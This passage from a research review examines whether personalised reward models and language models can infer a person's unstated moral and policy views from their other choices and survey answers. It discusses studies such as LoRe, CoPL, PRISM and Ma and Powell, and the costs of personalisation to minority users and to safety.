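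Statistical guarantees for these methods often assume that the items each person rates are selected at random. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive error bounds for individual users' preferences assuming that chance determines which pairs of items each user compares. People rarely choose topics at random. Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that contributors to the early version of Community Notes tended to rate content from the other political side and skip content from their own.

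Kim and Lee deleted survey answers in ways that depended on the answers themselves, and their model still did better than matrix factorisation and a standard statistical method for filling gaps. That is encouraging, but they chose the rule for deleting answers, and nobody knows the rule behind real refusals. Their model also did worse on questions that more people had declined or been unable to answer. An assistant faces the same difficulty with a user who talks freely about taxes and never mentions abortion. The user may have no view on abortion, or a strong one they would rather not share.

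## Reward models that learn each user's preferences from other users

Few users fill in a questionnaire for an assistant. Developers more often record which of two replies a user preferred and use these choices to train a reward model, which scores replies. The model has to infer people's preferences from choices between replies that differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with morality or policy.

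### From pairs of replies to a score

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives two replies the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a user prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

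The simplest reward model gives each reply a single score for all users. Suppose 70% of users prefer a reply that endorses a carbon tax and 30% prefer one that opposes it. The best-fitting difference between the two scores is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the model predicts the most common answer, the endorsement, for every user. It is wrong about the other 30%, and it stays wrong however many choices they make, because the scores don't depend on the user.

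A shared reward model's overall accuracy can hide how poorly it predicts choices on which users disagree. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) simulated two groups of users, one that put helpfulness first and one that put honesty first. A shared model predicted 74.5% of choices correctly when the groups agreed and 49.9% when they disagreed. Its overall accuracy was 61.8%, only about three points below a model that knew each user's group.

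### Shared directions and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each user a separate reward without training a separate model for each. Their formula, in the notation of later work, is

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀVwᵤ

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply and u is the user. The embedding e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes from the text. V is a table with 4,096 rows and K columns, where K is small. Each column is one way of scoring replies, so multiplying e by V turns a reply into K scores. The user's weights, wᵤ, determine how much each score counts. One column might reward brevity and another formality, but nobody labels the columns, and they may not match any quality that has a name.

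This is matrix factorisation with the reply's vector computed from its text, which lets the model score replies that nobody has rated.

The fitting has two stages. The first finds V and the weights of all the training users together. In the second, a new user makes a few choices, and the procedure keeps V fixed and finds the weights that make those choices most probable. With eight columns, V contains 32,768 numbers learned from the training users, while the new user needs only eight weights. The new user's choices therefore determine where that user falls along dimensions learned from other people's choices.

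LoRe's weights cannot be negative, and each user's weights must sum to 1. This is awkward for policy views because people often want opposite things. If a column rewards support for gun control, no permitted weight on it can represent a user who dislikes such support, so the model needs a second column that rewards opposition. A model that allows negative weights can represent both sides with one column.

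### What a choice can reveal

Suppose a new user picks reply y₁ over reply y₂. With V fixed, a basic fitting step changes the user's weights in proportion to

(1 − p)Vᵀ(e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₂))

where p is the probability the model had given to that choice. A surprising choice moves the weights further, but the direction depends only on how the two replies differ. If they score the same on a column, the choice is no evidence about that column's weight. (In LoRe, raising one weight forces others down because they sum to 1, but that adjustment isn't evidence about the user either.)

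In a simple example, replies differ in only two features, brevity and support for climate regulation, and weights can be negative. V has a separate column for each feature. A new user starts with weights of (0, 0), and the fit includes a penalty of half their squared length. Ten times, the user picks the shorter of two replies about cooking, which differ by (1, 0). The best-fitting weights are then (1.63, 0), which give the shorter reply an 84% chance of being picked in the next such comparison. But if two replies about carbon taxes are equally long and differ by (0, 1), the model gives each a 50% chance, however many more of these choices about cooking the user makes.

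Now suppose that training users who liked short replies also tended to like replies in favour of regulation, and that V has one column, (0.8, 0.6). The same ten choices produce a weight of 1.67. The reply in favour of regulation scores 0.6 × 1.67, or 1.0, higher than the other reply, so the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. The new user still hasn't expressed any view on the climate, so the prediction comes entirely from the link in the training data. The probability would be the same if that link were only a coincidence of which users took part.

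The single column also makes the link too strong. In this model, everyone's taste for regulation is exactly three quarters of their taste for brevity, so the two are perfectly correlated across users even if the true correlation is 0.2. Adding columns fixes this, but the user then has to make more varied choices. In their largest test with real people, Bose and colleagues had fewer than four choices per new user on average. Four choices can provide information about at most four directions, and fewer if the replies keep differing in the same way. An assistant would learn more about a user's view of carbon taxes from one choice between replies that disagree about them than from any number of choices about tone.

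### Placing a new user among existing ones

CoPL, a method by Choi and colleagues, builds a graph that links each user to the replies they chose and rejected. It repeatedly updates each user's vector from the vectors of those replies, and each reply's vector from the vectors of the users who rated it. Two users who never rated the same reply can therefore end up with similar vectors because both resemble a third user. To score a reply, a language model uses the user's vector to select one of several small sets of extra parameters.

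For a new user, CoPL finds existing users who liked at least one of the same replies. It averages their vectors, giving more weight to users whose predicted preferences better fit the new user's choices. CoPL therefore assigns the new user whatever preferences those people share, including ones that the new user's own choices gave no evidence about. These shared preferences could reflect real constraint between moral views, or any accidental correlation within the group. The method also requires people to rate the same replies. The 10,000 simulated users drew on a common pool of 25,993 pairs, but in ordinary conversations nearly every reply is unique, so the graph would break into disconnected pieces.

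*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tracks how uncertain a model is about a user. The method represents the user as a bell curve in each dimension instead of a point. A neural network turns each of the user's choices into an estimate with its own variance, and the method combines these estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. Combining four equally precise estimates gives a quarter of the variance of one. The method then compares the result with K reference curves, each with its own reward function, and gives more weight to the closest.

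If those reward functions disagree about a pair of replies, the model becomes less confident. It calculates the weighted mean m and variance s² of their score differences, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to

m / √(1 + πs²/8)

instead of m. Suppose two functions have equal weight, and one puts the first reply ahead by 4 points while the other puts it behind by 2. The mean lead is 1, which would ordinarily mean a probability of 73%. With a variance of 9, the probability falls to 62%. The adjustment never changes which reply the model favours, but it makes the stated probabilities more honest. On PRISM, a dataset of real users, they differed from actual frequencies by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for a shared reward.

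PRISM is one of the few public datasets suited to these methods. It contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries who talked to 21 language models, often about value-laden subjects. The table compares accuracy for new users on PRISM and on simulated groups.

| Method and test | Shared reward | Personalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe on PRISM, as published | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| LoRe on PRISM, rerun by Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% |
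| Variational factorisation on PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| CoPL, two simulated groups | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| CoPL, four simulated groups | 55.7% | 61.6% |

LoRe's ten-point gain appears to be the result of a bug. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code stored chosen replies as plain text but rejected replies as lists. This added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected replies, so a model could identify the chosen reply from formatting alone. Correcting the bug lowered accuracy on withheld choices from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings. The researchers report that LoRe's developers, in correspondence, attributed the high published scores to the same bug.

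The variational method's gain of 1.4 points is more credible but small, and it may not all come from knowing the user. When Lee and colleagues replaced their adjusted formula with the ordinary Bradley-Terry one during training, accuracy for new users fell to 58.1%, below the shared reward's. The adjustment evidently matters a lot, and it might work partly by making training more stable. Scoring each user with another user's weights would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the user.

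CoPL's larger gain comes from simulated users, each of whom follows one of only four sets of priorities. A few choices on which users with different priorities disagree are enough to identify the set a user follows and predict the rest of their preferences. Real people's moral views are far less orderly, as the large idiosyncratic share in the surveys showed.

None of these methods can personalise a reward for someone who hasn't made any choices. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) replaces the user's weights with a function of attributes such as age and education, so the model can predict a user's preferences before their first choice. For moral and policy views, this amounts to guessing from demographics, which did barely better than always guessing the most common answer in Park and colleagues' study.

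### Separating what users share from what divides them

A personalised reward model can beat the model it started from just by learning better what nearly everyone likes. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to measure that part separately. They split each user's weights in two:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

All users share w̄, and each user u has their own δᵤ. Vw̄ is a direction in embedding space that describes common preferences, and Vδᵤ describes how user u departs from them. Training penalises the sizes of w̄ and δᵤ separately, and the weights can be negative. After fitting, the researchers can set every δᵤ to zero and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

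They applied this to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset with 15,000 participants from five countries. They used 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, who had made a median of 225 choices each. The existing reward model predicted 64.0% of withheld choices correctly, and the fitted model about 67%. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the improvement came from the shared direction.

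A penalty that was too strong could have suppressed the personal parts, but removing it didn't help. Restricting the test to the 37 users with at least 250 choices didn't help either. The researchers then learned the shared direction from 140 users and fitted only δᵤ for the other 60. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of these new users' choices. Adding a δᵤ fitted to five choices reduced this to 65.4%, and even with 50 choices it was 66.1%. On PRISM, a user's own direction predicted their withheld choices about as well as another user's did.

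Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method can find individual differences by adding an artificial preference to PRISM's data. Using the real embeddings, they removed any existing preference along one direction, then made one group of users like that direction and another group dislike it. With 15 choices per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough data per user for the method to detect a strong, simple division. But the artificial preference was large and had only two forms, and the researchers say that weaker or differently encoded preferences could have gone undetected.

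Differences over policy might well have too small an effect to show up in an overall score. Suppose one withheld pair in twenty depended on a political position, and knowing the user raised accuracy on those pairs by four points, the same gain that knowing one other policy answer gives on an average issue. Overall accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, about as much as the measured effect of the personal parts varied between runs. A study that reported accuracy separately for political prompts would be much more informative.

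#### What the directions mean

The personal directions on real data were almost identical to the shared one, so Eldagla and colleagues had no reliable individual differences to interpret. They interpreted only the shared direction, by comparing it with eleven named concepts. For each concept, they had a language model write pairs of replies that differed in that quality, then averaged the differences between the paired replies' embeddings to get a direction. They then measured the cosine between each concept's direction and the shared one, which is 1 if the two directions are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated.

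On Community Alignment, seven concepts scored outside the range that random directions would produce: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity, formatting, factuality and, with a negative sign, repetition. The first five still did after the researchers subtracted what the shared direction had in common with the existing reward model. "Diversity" here is a measure of text quality. All seven cosines were below 0.08, so the concepts describe only a small part of what the shared direction rewards.

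None of the eleven concepts was a political position or a particular moral view. The two closest, "values" and "safety", had cosines of 0.03 and did not pass the test. Their directions were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.98 between them, so the method could hardly have distinguished a preference about values from one about safety. When a different language model wrote the example replies, the direction for repetition pointed partly the opposite way, and diversity no longer passed the test.

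For PRISM, the shared direction predicted 63.3% of withheld choices, compared with 59.0% for the existing reward model, and it was almost unrelated to that model's own direction. This shows that PRISM's users share preferences that the existing model didn't capture, but it doesn't show whether any of those preferences are moral.

### New users or new topics

These tests mostly measure whether a model can predict a new user's choices, or new choices by a user it already has data on. Predicting one moral view from another is a different task. A model could pass the usual test by learning that someone likes short answers, because that taste would affect both the choices used to fit the model and the withheld ones.

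| Study | Are some users new? | What is withheld from those users? | Whole topics withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Yes, half of PRISM's users | Half of each user's interactions | No |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes, 100 simulated users | Pairs outside the common pool | No |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Yes, 60 people | Some turns of conversation | No |

Splitting by turns can put one part of a conversation in the training set and another in the test set. This should make a user's own preferences look more useful than they are, which makes it more striking that Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit.

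To test moral inference, researchers could fit a new user's weights to choices about, for example, economic policy and then predict that user's choices about sexual morality. They would compare these predictions with those from the shared reward and from another user's weights. The test would be easier if the training users had made choices in both domains, because V could then reflect how their views go together. It would be harder if no training user had made choices about sexual morality, because the model would have to infer from the text alone how that domain relates to economic policy. Kim and Lee's weak results on unasked survey questions suggest that the model would predict poorly in the harder test.

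None of the studies examined here runs either version with a reward model on moral or policy issues. The closest evidence comes from Andreou and Sirivianos, who worked outside reward modelling and predicted how Community Notes raters would judge notes on COVID and Ukraine.

In another experiment, Eldagla and colleagues took the shared direction learned from PRISM and tested it on Community Alignment. It predicted 59.8% of choices, compared with 63.6% for the existing reward model and 70.5% for a direction fitted to Community Alignment itself. (The 70.5% comes from a different fit from the 67% above.) Even preferences that PRISM's users shared did not carry over well, but the two datasets differ in their participants and replies as well as their topics.

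Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, do withhold whole domains of conversation, but they train a language model to write replies instead of scoring them. They summarise a user's stable preferences in words and store each domain's conventions separately, so that habits from one domain don't distort another. They also limit how far a few examples can change the model. Their system's win rate fell 47.9% less in new domains than that of the best competing method. The preferences they study include style, depth of reasoning and use of evidence. Someone who wants citations in medical answers may well want them in legal ones, but that doesn't show whether their view on taxes predicts their view on abortion.

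### Costs to minorities and safety

Learning a user's preferences from other users' data can help most people and still harm someone with unusual preferences. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. One dataset contains five real annotators' choices between summaries, and the other two contain simulated users. None of the datasets concerns moral or policy views.

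Personalisation helped more when users disagreed more. On the summaries, where annotators mostly agreed, the best method reached 68%, compared with 64% for a shared reward. In a simulation built around opposing tastes in expertise, detail and style, the best method reached 86% and a shared reward 49%. Simulated users never contradict themselves, so this second gap would probably be smaller with real people.

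In the other simulation, one of eight users agreed with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. The table shows how accurately three kinds of model predicted that user's choices. The averages are calculated from each user's accuracy.

| Reward model | Average of all eight users | Minority user |
|---|---|---|
| One shared by everyone | 72% | 35% |
| Personal vectors, learned together with other users | 84% | 57% |
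| A separate model for each user | 81% | 71% |

The shared model did worse than a coin toss for the minority user, because it had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to someone who usually disagreed. The model with personal vectors had the best average but was 14 points worse for the minority user than a separate model, a gap that the average would not have shown. Predictions could be similarly poor for a person who holds left-wing views on economics and conservative views on sexuality if most training users hold one of the usual combinations of views.

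It would be hard to solve this problem by training a separate model for each user. The simulation had 333,000 samples for eight users, while people on PRISM made a handful of choices each. With so little data per person, a model has to infer a user's preferences from other users' choices, and its guesses will be worst for people with rare combinations of views.

Dong and colleagues also found that fitting reward models to users' choices could make the models worse at recognising safe replies, a loss they call a "personalisation tax". Before this training, their starting model picked the better reply in 92% of a standard set of safety comparisons.

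| Training data | Safety score, separate models | Safety score, shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' choices between summaries | 93% | 87% |
| Eight simulated users | 88% | 83% |
| Simulated users with opposing tastes | 82% | 70% |

The name is misleading, because the shared model lost more than the separate ones on every dataset. Most of the damage probably came from training on these choices at all, and contradictory choices seem to have done the most harm. On the users with opposing tastes, the shared model's reasoning score fell from 84% to 58%, while its accuracy on their choices stayed at chance. The separate models kept a reasoning score of 77%, but they too became less safe. A developer would have had no warning of this from the training data, which contained nothing about safety.

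## Tests of language models on a person's withheld answers

A reward model learns about a new user partly from other users' choices. A developer can also skip that training, give a general-purpose language model some of a person's survey answers, and ask it to predict one that was withheld. The model has no table of other respondents' answers, so it has to infer the withheld answer from the others using what it learned from its training text, or the wording of the questions.

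The results depend heavily on what the prompt contains. Some studies give the model a demographic profile, some the person's earlier answers, and some both. The two inputs overlap, because "demographics" often includes political party or ideology. Predicting well from a profile shows only that a model can guess from group membership. To test whether it can infer one view from another, researchers have to supply earlier answers, and it then matters how similar those answers are to the withheld one.

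### Earlier answers on the same topic

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, ran an early version of this test with GPT-3. They used Pew Research Center surveys on 15 topics and sampled 100 people per topic. A fifth of each person's answers on the topic were available for the prompt, and the model had to predict the rest.

| What GPT-3 saw | Exact answers predicted |
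|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 43% |
| Demographics, party and ideology | 47% |
| Eight earlier answers | 52% |
| Demographics, party, ideology and eight earlier answers | 54% |

Eight answers were thus more useful than a full profile. The researchers had chosen the eight whose wording was closest to the target question. Supplying the profile and up to 16 answers not selected this way gave 51%, so the extra answers seem to have made the predictions worse.

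All the earlier answers came from the same topic as the withheld one, so the test was easier than inferring a view on climate policy from a view on guns. One prompt about guns included the person's answers that they sometimes went to gun shows and owned a gun for sport shooting, and the model had to predict how important they thought it was for gun owners to take safety courses. Adding earlier answers to the profile raised accuracy from 51% to 63% on guns but only from 51% to 52% on political views, perhaps because the profile already included party and ideology.

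It is hard to tell whether a model has inferred an answer or copied one, as in an error that Hwang and colleagues describe as common. Given the profile of a Black Protestant Democrat, the model correctly predicted that "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" described the person well. When the prompt added that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well, the model wrongly changed its prediction about Black Lives Matter to "does not describe me well". It may have used a real link between the two views in the American public, or it may have repeated the answer from a similarly worded question.

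Hwang and colleagues also argue that ideology is a poor guide to opinion, since about 80% of the pairs of people with similar opinions had different ideologies. But only about 16% of all pairs shared an ideology, so some of that 80% reflects how rare a shared ideology was. On political views, 40% of like-minded pairs shared an ideology, compared with 17% of all pairs. On guns, the figures were 19% and 16%. Ideology therefore helped predict political views but was of very little help in predicting answers about guns.

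### Does the model only match the wording?

Ma and Powell designed their study to separate knowledge of people's views from similarity of wording. They had GPT-4o predict each of their 376 participants' answers to each of 64 statements from the person's answers to three or eight others, without demographic information. In one version, the prompt used the statements most similar in wording to the target, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In the other, the researchers excluded every statement with a cosine similarity above 0.20 and used the remaining statements whose answers correlated most strongly with answers to the target among the participants.

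For comparison, the researchers trained a random forest on the same inputs and tested it on participants who were not in its training data. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits people into groups by their answers.

| Statements supplied | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Three similar | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| Eight similar | 45.2% | 49.6% |
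| Three dissimilar | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| Eight dissimilar | 41.9% | 45.5% |

GPT-4o lost 3.3 points when the eight statements were dissimilar, and the random forest lost 4.1. Most of the drop probably occurred because these statements were less informative about the target. GPT-4o could evidently make some use of links between differently worded views.

It is harder to judge how much of GPT-4o's accuracy depended on knowing the individual. Ma and Powell put chance at 29.4%. Guessing at random among five answers would be right 20% of the time, so their figure presumably accounts for some answers being more popular. If it assumes guessing each answer as often as people gave it, always guessing the most common answer would beat 29.4%, and GPT-4o would have gained less from the person's other answers than a comparison with 29.4% suggests.

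The dissimilar statements also gave the model more help than an assistant could expect, because the researchers picked them using the participants' own answers to the target. An assistant usually has only the views a user happens to have mentioned.

For 14 of the 64 targets, the random forest did better with eight dissimilar statements than with eight similar ones. On these targets, GPT-4o also did better with dissimilar statements, by 42.2% to 40.8%. Ma and Powell take this as clear evidence that it doesn't rely on wording alone. The forest gained more, rising from 45.1% to 47.6%, and they infer that GPT-4o still relied on similarity to some extent. That second inference is shaky because they selected these targets for the forest's better results with dissimilar statements, which would exaggerate its gain. Across all 64 targets, GPT-4o was no closer to the forest with similar statements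 than with dissimilar ones.

*LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared newer language models with a method that uses only wording. The method turns each possible answer into a sentence and picks the one whose embedding is closest to that of an answer the person has already given. Similarity of wording can predict answers well; in earlier work that the paper cites, it explained 60% to 86% of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire.

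The two surveys covered attitudes to automated vehicles (22 questions, 500 people) and light electric vehicles (21 questions, 426 people). The language models were given 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers. On automated vehicles, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small all beat the wording method at every level. On light electric vehicles, none of them had a clear advantage with only 20% of the answers (about four). At 50%, the Gemini and GPT models were ahead, and at 80% only Gemini was.

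Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that one reason for the difference is that the language models may have been trained on the automated vehicle data, since only that data set is public. They also note that automated vehicles are more widely studied, which would give a model more related text to learn from even if its training data did not include the answers. Neither survey concerns moral or policy views in general, and many more people write about abortion and taxes than about electric scooters. But a user's views on a local planning dispute might be closer to the light electric vehicle case, and an assistant will often have only about four answers to work from.

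### Estimated links between pairs of views

Ma and Powell also tested whether GPT-4o had learned which views go together. For each ordered pair of statements, they told it a person's answer to the first and asked it to predict that person's answer to the second. They repeated this for each of the five possible answers to the first statement, which took 20,160 prompts in total. For each pair, they then correlated the five supplied answers with the five predictions.

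These estimates correlated at 0.77 with the correlations among the participants, and at 0.72 for pairs with dissimilar wording. A person could learn much from GPT-4o about which American attitudes are strongly linked and in which direction. The reported 95% interval, 0.76 to 0.78, is too narrow because it treats 4,032 ordered pairs as independent when they come from only 64 statements.

The participants' correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, with most near the middle, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. Ma and Powell conclude that GPT-4o reliably overestimates how strongly views are linked. They may be right, but the method would produce much of this clustering even if the model had learned the correct strength of these links.

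Suppose that answers to two statements both average 3 on the five-point scale, have the same spread, and correlate at 0.3. If the relationship is linear, people who answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the first statement will average 2.4, 2.7, 3, 3.3 and 3.6 on the second. A model that learned this relationship exactly but had to reply with a whole number would predict 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. These predictions correlate with the answers to the first statement at 0.89. The human correlation is only 0.3 because people who give the same answer to the first statement differ widely on the second. The researchers set GPT-4o's sampling temperature close to zero, so it gave nearly the same reply every time and its predictions had almost none of this variation.

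If the model had wrongly learned a correlation of 0.8, it would predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the method would report a correlation of 1. The two models have learned very different correlations, but their scores are close, at 0.89 and 1. A more informative measure would be how far the prediction moves for each one-point change in the supplied answer, which is 0.4 points for the first model and 1 point for the second.

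Ma and Powell acknowledge that using only five outputs per pair is a limitation. They tried sampling repeatedly and asking for probabilities, but report that neither added much variety or improved the estimates. Whether language models link views too tightly is therefore a question for studies that simulate whole populations, which can compare the spread of the models' answers with the spread of real people's answers.

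The evidence that wording biases the estimates has a similar weakness. The study divided the pairs by whether their human correlations were stronger or weaker than the similarity of their wording would suggest. Relative to the other pairs, GPT-4o underestimated 70.5% of the stronger ones and overestimated 64.9% of the weaker ones. But almost any imperfect estimate will tend to be too low for cases selected for their high true values and too high for those selected for their low ones, so an estimator that ignored wording could show the same pattern.

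### One belief and its neighbours

In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) tested how much knowing one of a person's beliefs helps a language model predict others. They used 2018 data from 564 Americans who rated 64 claims on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". A factor analysis sorted the claims into nine groups, such as the supernatural, religion, health and partisan politics. For each group, they gave the model the person's rating of the claim most strongly tied to the factor and had it predict the person's ratings of the others. The table gives GPT-4o mini's average error, the mean distance between its predicted rating and the person's.

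| What GPT-4o mini saw | All nine groups | Supernatural | Partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.19 |
| Demographics | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.19 |
| Demographics and a belief from another group | 1.35 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Demographics and a belief from the same group | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Showing the model a belief from the same group reduced its average error by 0.17, while a belief from another group didn't help. This contrast is partly built into the design, because the factor analysis forces the nine factors to be uncorrelated, so a claim that belongs to one factor is chosen to be a poor guide to the others.

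The gain for partisan claims was very small. These claims come closest in the study to testing inference across policy issues, because the supplied belief was that states with stricter gun control have fewer gun deaths, and the withheld ones included claims about global warming, the federal deficit and trade unions. The gain was largest for the supernatural claims, which were the most alike in subject. They concern things like talking to the dead and seeing ghosts, so a person's answer to one is an obvious clue to their answer to another.

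The demographic profile included political leaning but didn't reduce the partisan error either. This makes it less likely that the partisan gain was small because the profile already contained the information. Another possible reason is that the partisan items are claims of fact. Developers train assistants to state facts correctly, which may pull a simulated person's answers towards the accepted view on global warming, whatever the prompt says about that person. If so, a model might do better with policy positions, which have no accepted answer.

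Some of the overall gain came from copying the supplied ratings. Chuang and colleagues tested this by stating each supplied belief twice, once as the person had rated it and once with both the claim and the rating reversed. GPT-4o mini then had no single rating to repeat, and its error rose from 1.16 to 1.21. This was still below its error of 1.33 when predicting from demographics, so most of the improvement remained. The study compares the prompts only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them predicts better than assigning everyone the typical human rating.

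GPT-3.5 improved more on partisan claims when the researchers trained it on people's answers than when they put the answers in the prompt. Its error fell from 1.41 with demographics to 1.34 when the prompt supplied the gun-control belief, and to 1.25 after training on that claim. Training on an unrelated claim also reduced the error to 1.35, so only part of the improvement came from the link between partisan beliefs.

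### From one policy area to another

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person's views in one policy area help to predict their views in another. They kept data from 54 people, who filled in questionnaires and explained their thinking to a chatbot about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what can be built where). The model had to predict withheld answers about how a consideration affects a person's position, such as whether more accurate and reliable technology would make someone more or less favourable to surveillance cameras.

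| What the model saw | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| The person's interview on a different topic | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 54.5% | 60.4% |
| The person's demographics only | 58.5% | 50.9% |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right 65.8% of the time. Only 13 people answered again two weeks later, and they matched their earlier answers 84.8% of the time. With an interview on the right topic, GPT-4o's accuracy was nearly halfway from the first figure to the second.

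With an interview on a different topic, both models scored below the 66% or so that guessing the most common answer would have achieved, and GPT-4o did no better than with demographics alone. There were only 356 withheld answers, so differences of two or three points between the lower rows mean little, but the 16-point drop from changing the topic is too large to dismiss. The models seem to have inferred answers from irrelevant interviews instead of falling back on the most common answer.

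Li and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models match associations within a topic and don't build a consistent picture of the person. The drop could also have occurred because the people themselves were not consistent across the three topics. Someone's reasons for supporting cameras may be little help in predicting their reasons for opposing new flats, and then no model could make the inference. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to fit a simple statistical model to the same people's answers across topics, as Ma and Powell did with their random forest, but 54 people are too few for that.

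Newer models did no better within a topic. GPT-5.1 scored 73.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0%, and a version of Qwen2.5 with only 7 billion parameters scored 77.2%. The test across topics included only two models, so it doesn't show whether newer models do better across topics.

They also asked how people's views would shift under a hypothetical change, such as keeping camera footage for only two days. GPT-4o's predictions were close enough to count as correct 63.1% of the time when it was given an interview on the same topic, and 44.6% when the interview was on a different one. Always predicting the most common answer scored 58.2%. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a view would change in only 49% of cases, but got the direction right in 89%. Its main error was predicting no change when people said their view would shift.

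### Long histories of answers

If relevance matters more than quantity, organising a person's answers before giving them to the model might help. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, tested this on Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 people's answers to about 500 questions each. For 100 of these people, a language model rewrote the survey transcript as a three-part profile of their background and beliefs, how they make decisions, and what they value. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, then predicted withheld answers from either the profile or the raw transcript.

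The profile raised accuracy by 1.3 points for nano and 1.2 for mini. Most of the gain came from the part about what the person values, and it was concentrated in questions about which products people would buy at a given price. That part drew on the person's earlier answers about what they would pay, so once again the most useful information was close to what the model had to predict. But when Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 withheld tasks equally, only the overall gain for mini remained statistically significant.

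The transcripts contain political and policy beliefs, but the withheld questions concern prices and common errors of reasoning. The study therefore provides evidence about how to present a long history to a model, but little about inferring one policy view from another. Researchers could test such inference with the same data by withholding the policy answers and keeping the rest of each transcript.

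### Demographic profiles against a lookup table

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave models a profile of each person but none of the person's earlier answers. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For the American survey, the profile included political views, party, age, sex, race, education and region. For the international survey, it contained age group, sex, education, country, and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside.

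The main comparison was with a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real respondents with the same profile, or among a broader group when too few match. Chen and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each demographic characteristic shifts the probability of each answer. They built both from half of the respondents and tested them on the other half.

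On the American questions, the logistic regression predicted 62.2% of answers correctly, while the lookup table and the best language model each predicted 58.9%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table predicted 38.8% correctly and the language models between 17% and 28%, depending on the model and on whether the prompt asked for a single answer or a probability for each option.

Counting only exact matches exaggerates the international gap, because some questions have long scales on which a near miss counts as a failure. On questions with ordered answers, the best model's single answer was off by an average of 1.83 scale points, compared with 1.74 for the lookup table, which is a much smaller gap. The models also did worse than the lookup table when Chen and colleagues scored the probabilities the models gave to people's actual answers.

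The larger models did not reliably do better than the smaller ones. On the American questions, Haiku beat Sonnet by 58.7% to 56.3% when the prompt asked for a single answer. These results do not show how well the models could do with a person's earlier answers.

The comparison also favours the simple methods because the lookup table had real people's answers to the question it was predicting, while the language models had to rely on what they had learned from text. A language model can make predictions for questions that nobody has asked, which a lookup table cannot do. This is the strongest reason to use one, although Kim and Lee's predictions for such questions were poor.

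Language models' advantage may not last long once people start answering. Ma and Powell's random forest was trained on only about 340 people at a time, but it predicted answers more accurately than GPT-4o did from the same eight statements.

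## Simulated populations: whether language models link views too tightly

Ma and Powell had only GPT-4o's best guess at each answer, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned the right correlations or exaggerated ones. Simulating a whole population avoids this problem. Researchers give a language model hundreds of descriptions of people, have it answer a survey as each of them, and correlate the answers of these *simulated respondents* as they would real people's. If two issues are more strongly correlated in the model's answers than among the people it imitates, the difference is *excess correlation*.

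If simulated users' views are linked too tightly, a preference model that developers train or test on those users will look better at inferring unstated views than it will be with real people.

### Right percentages, wrong combinations

Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support each of two policies, and that the parties are equal in size. Within each party, support for one policy is unrelated to support for the other. The two views then correlate at 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, across the population. A model that hears only a person's party could simulate these people in several ways:

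| How the model answers | Individual answers it gets right | Overall support for each policy | Correlation between the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the party's true proportions | 58% | 50% | 0.16 |
| With the party's usual answer nine times in ten | 66% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Always with the party's usual answer | 70% | 50% | 1 |

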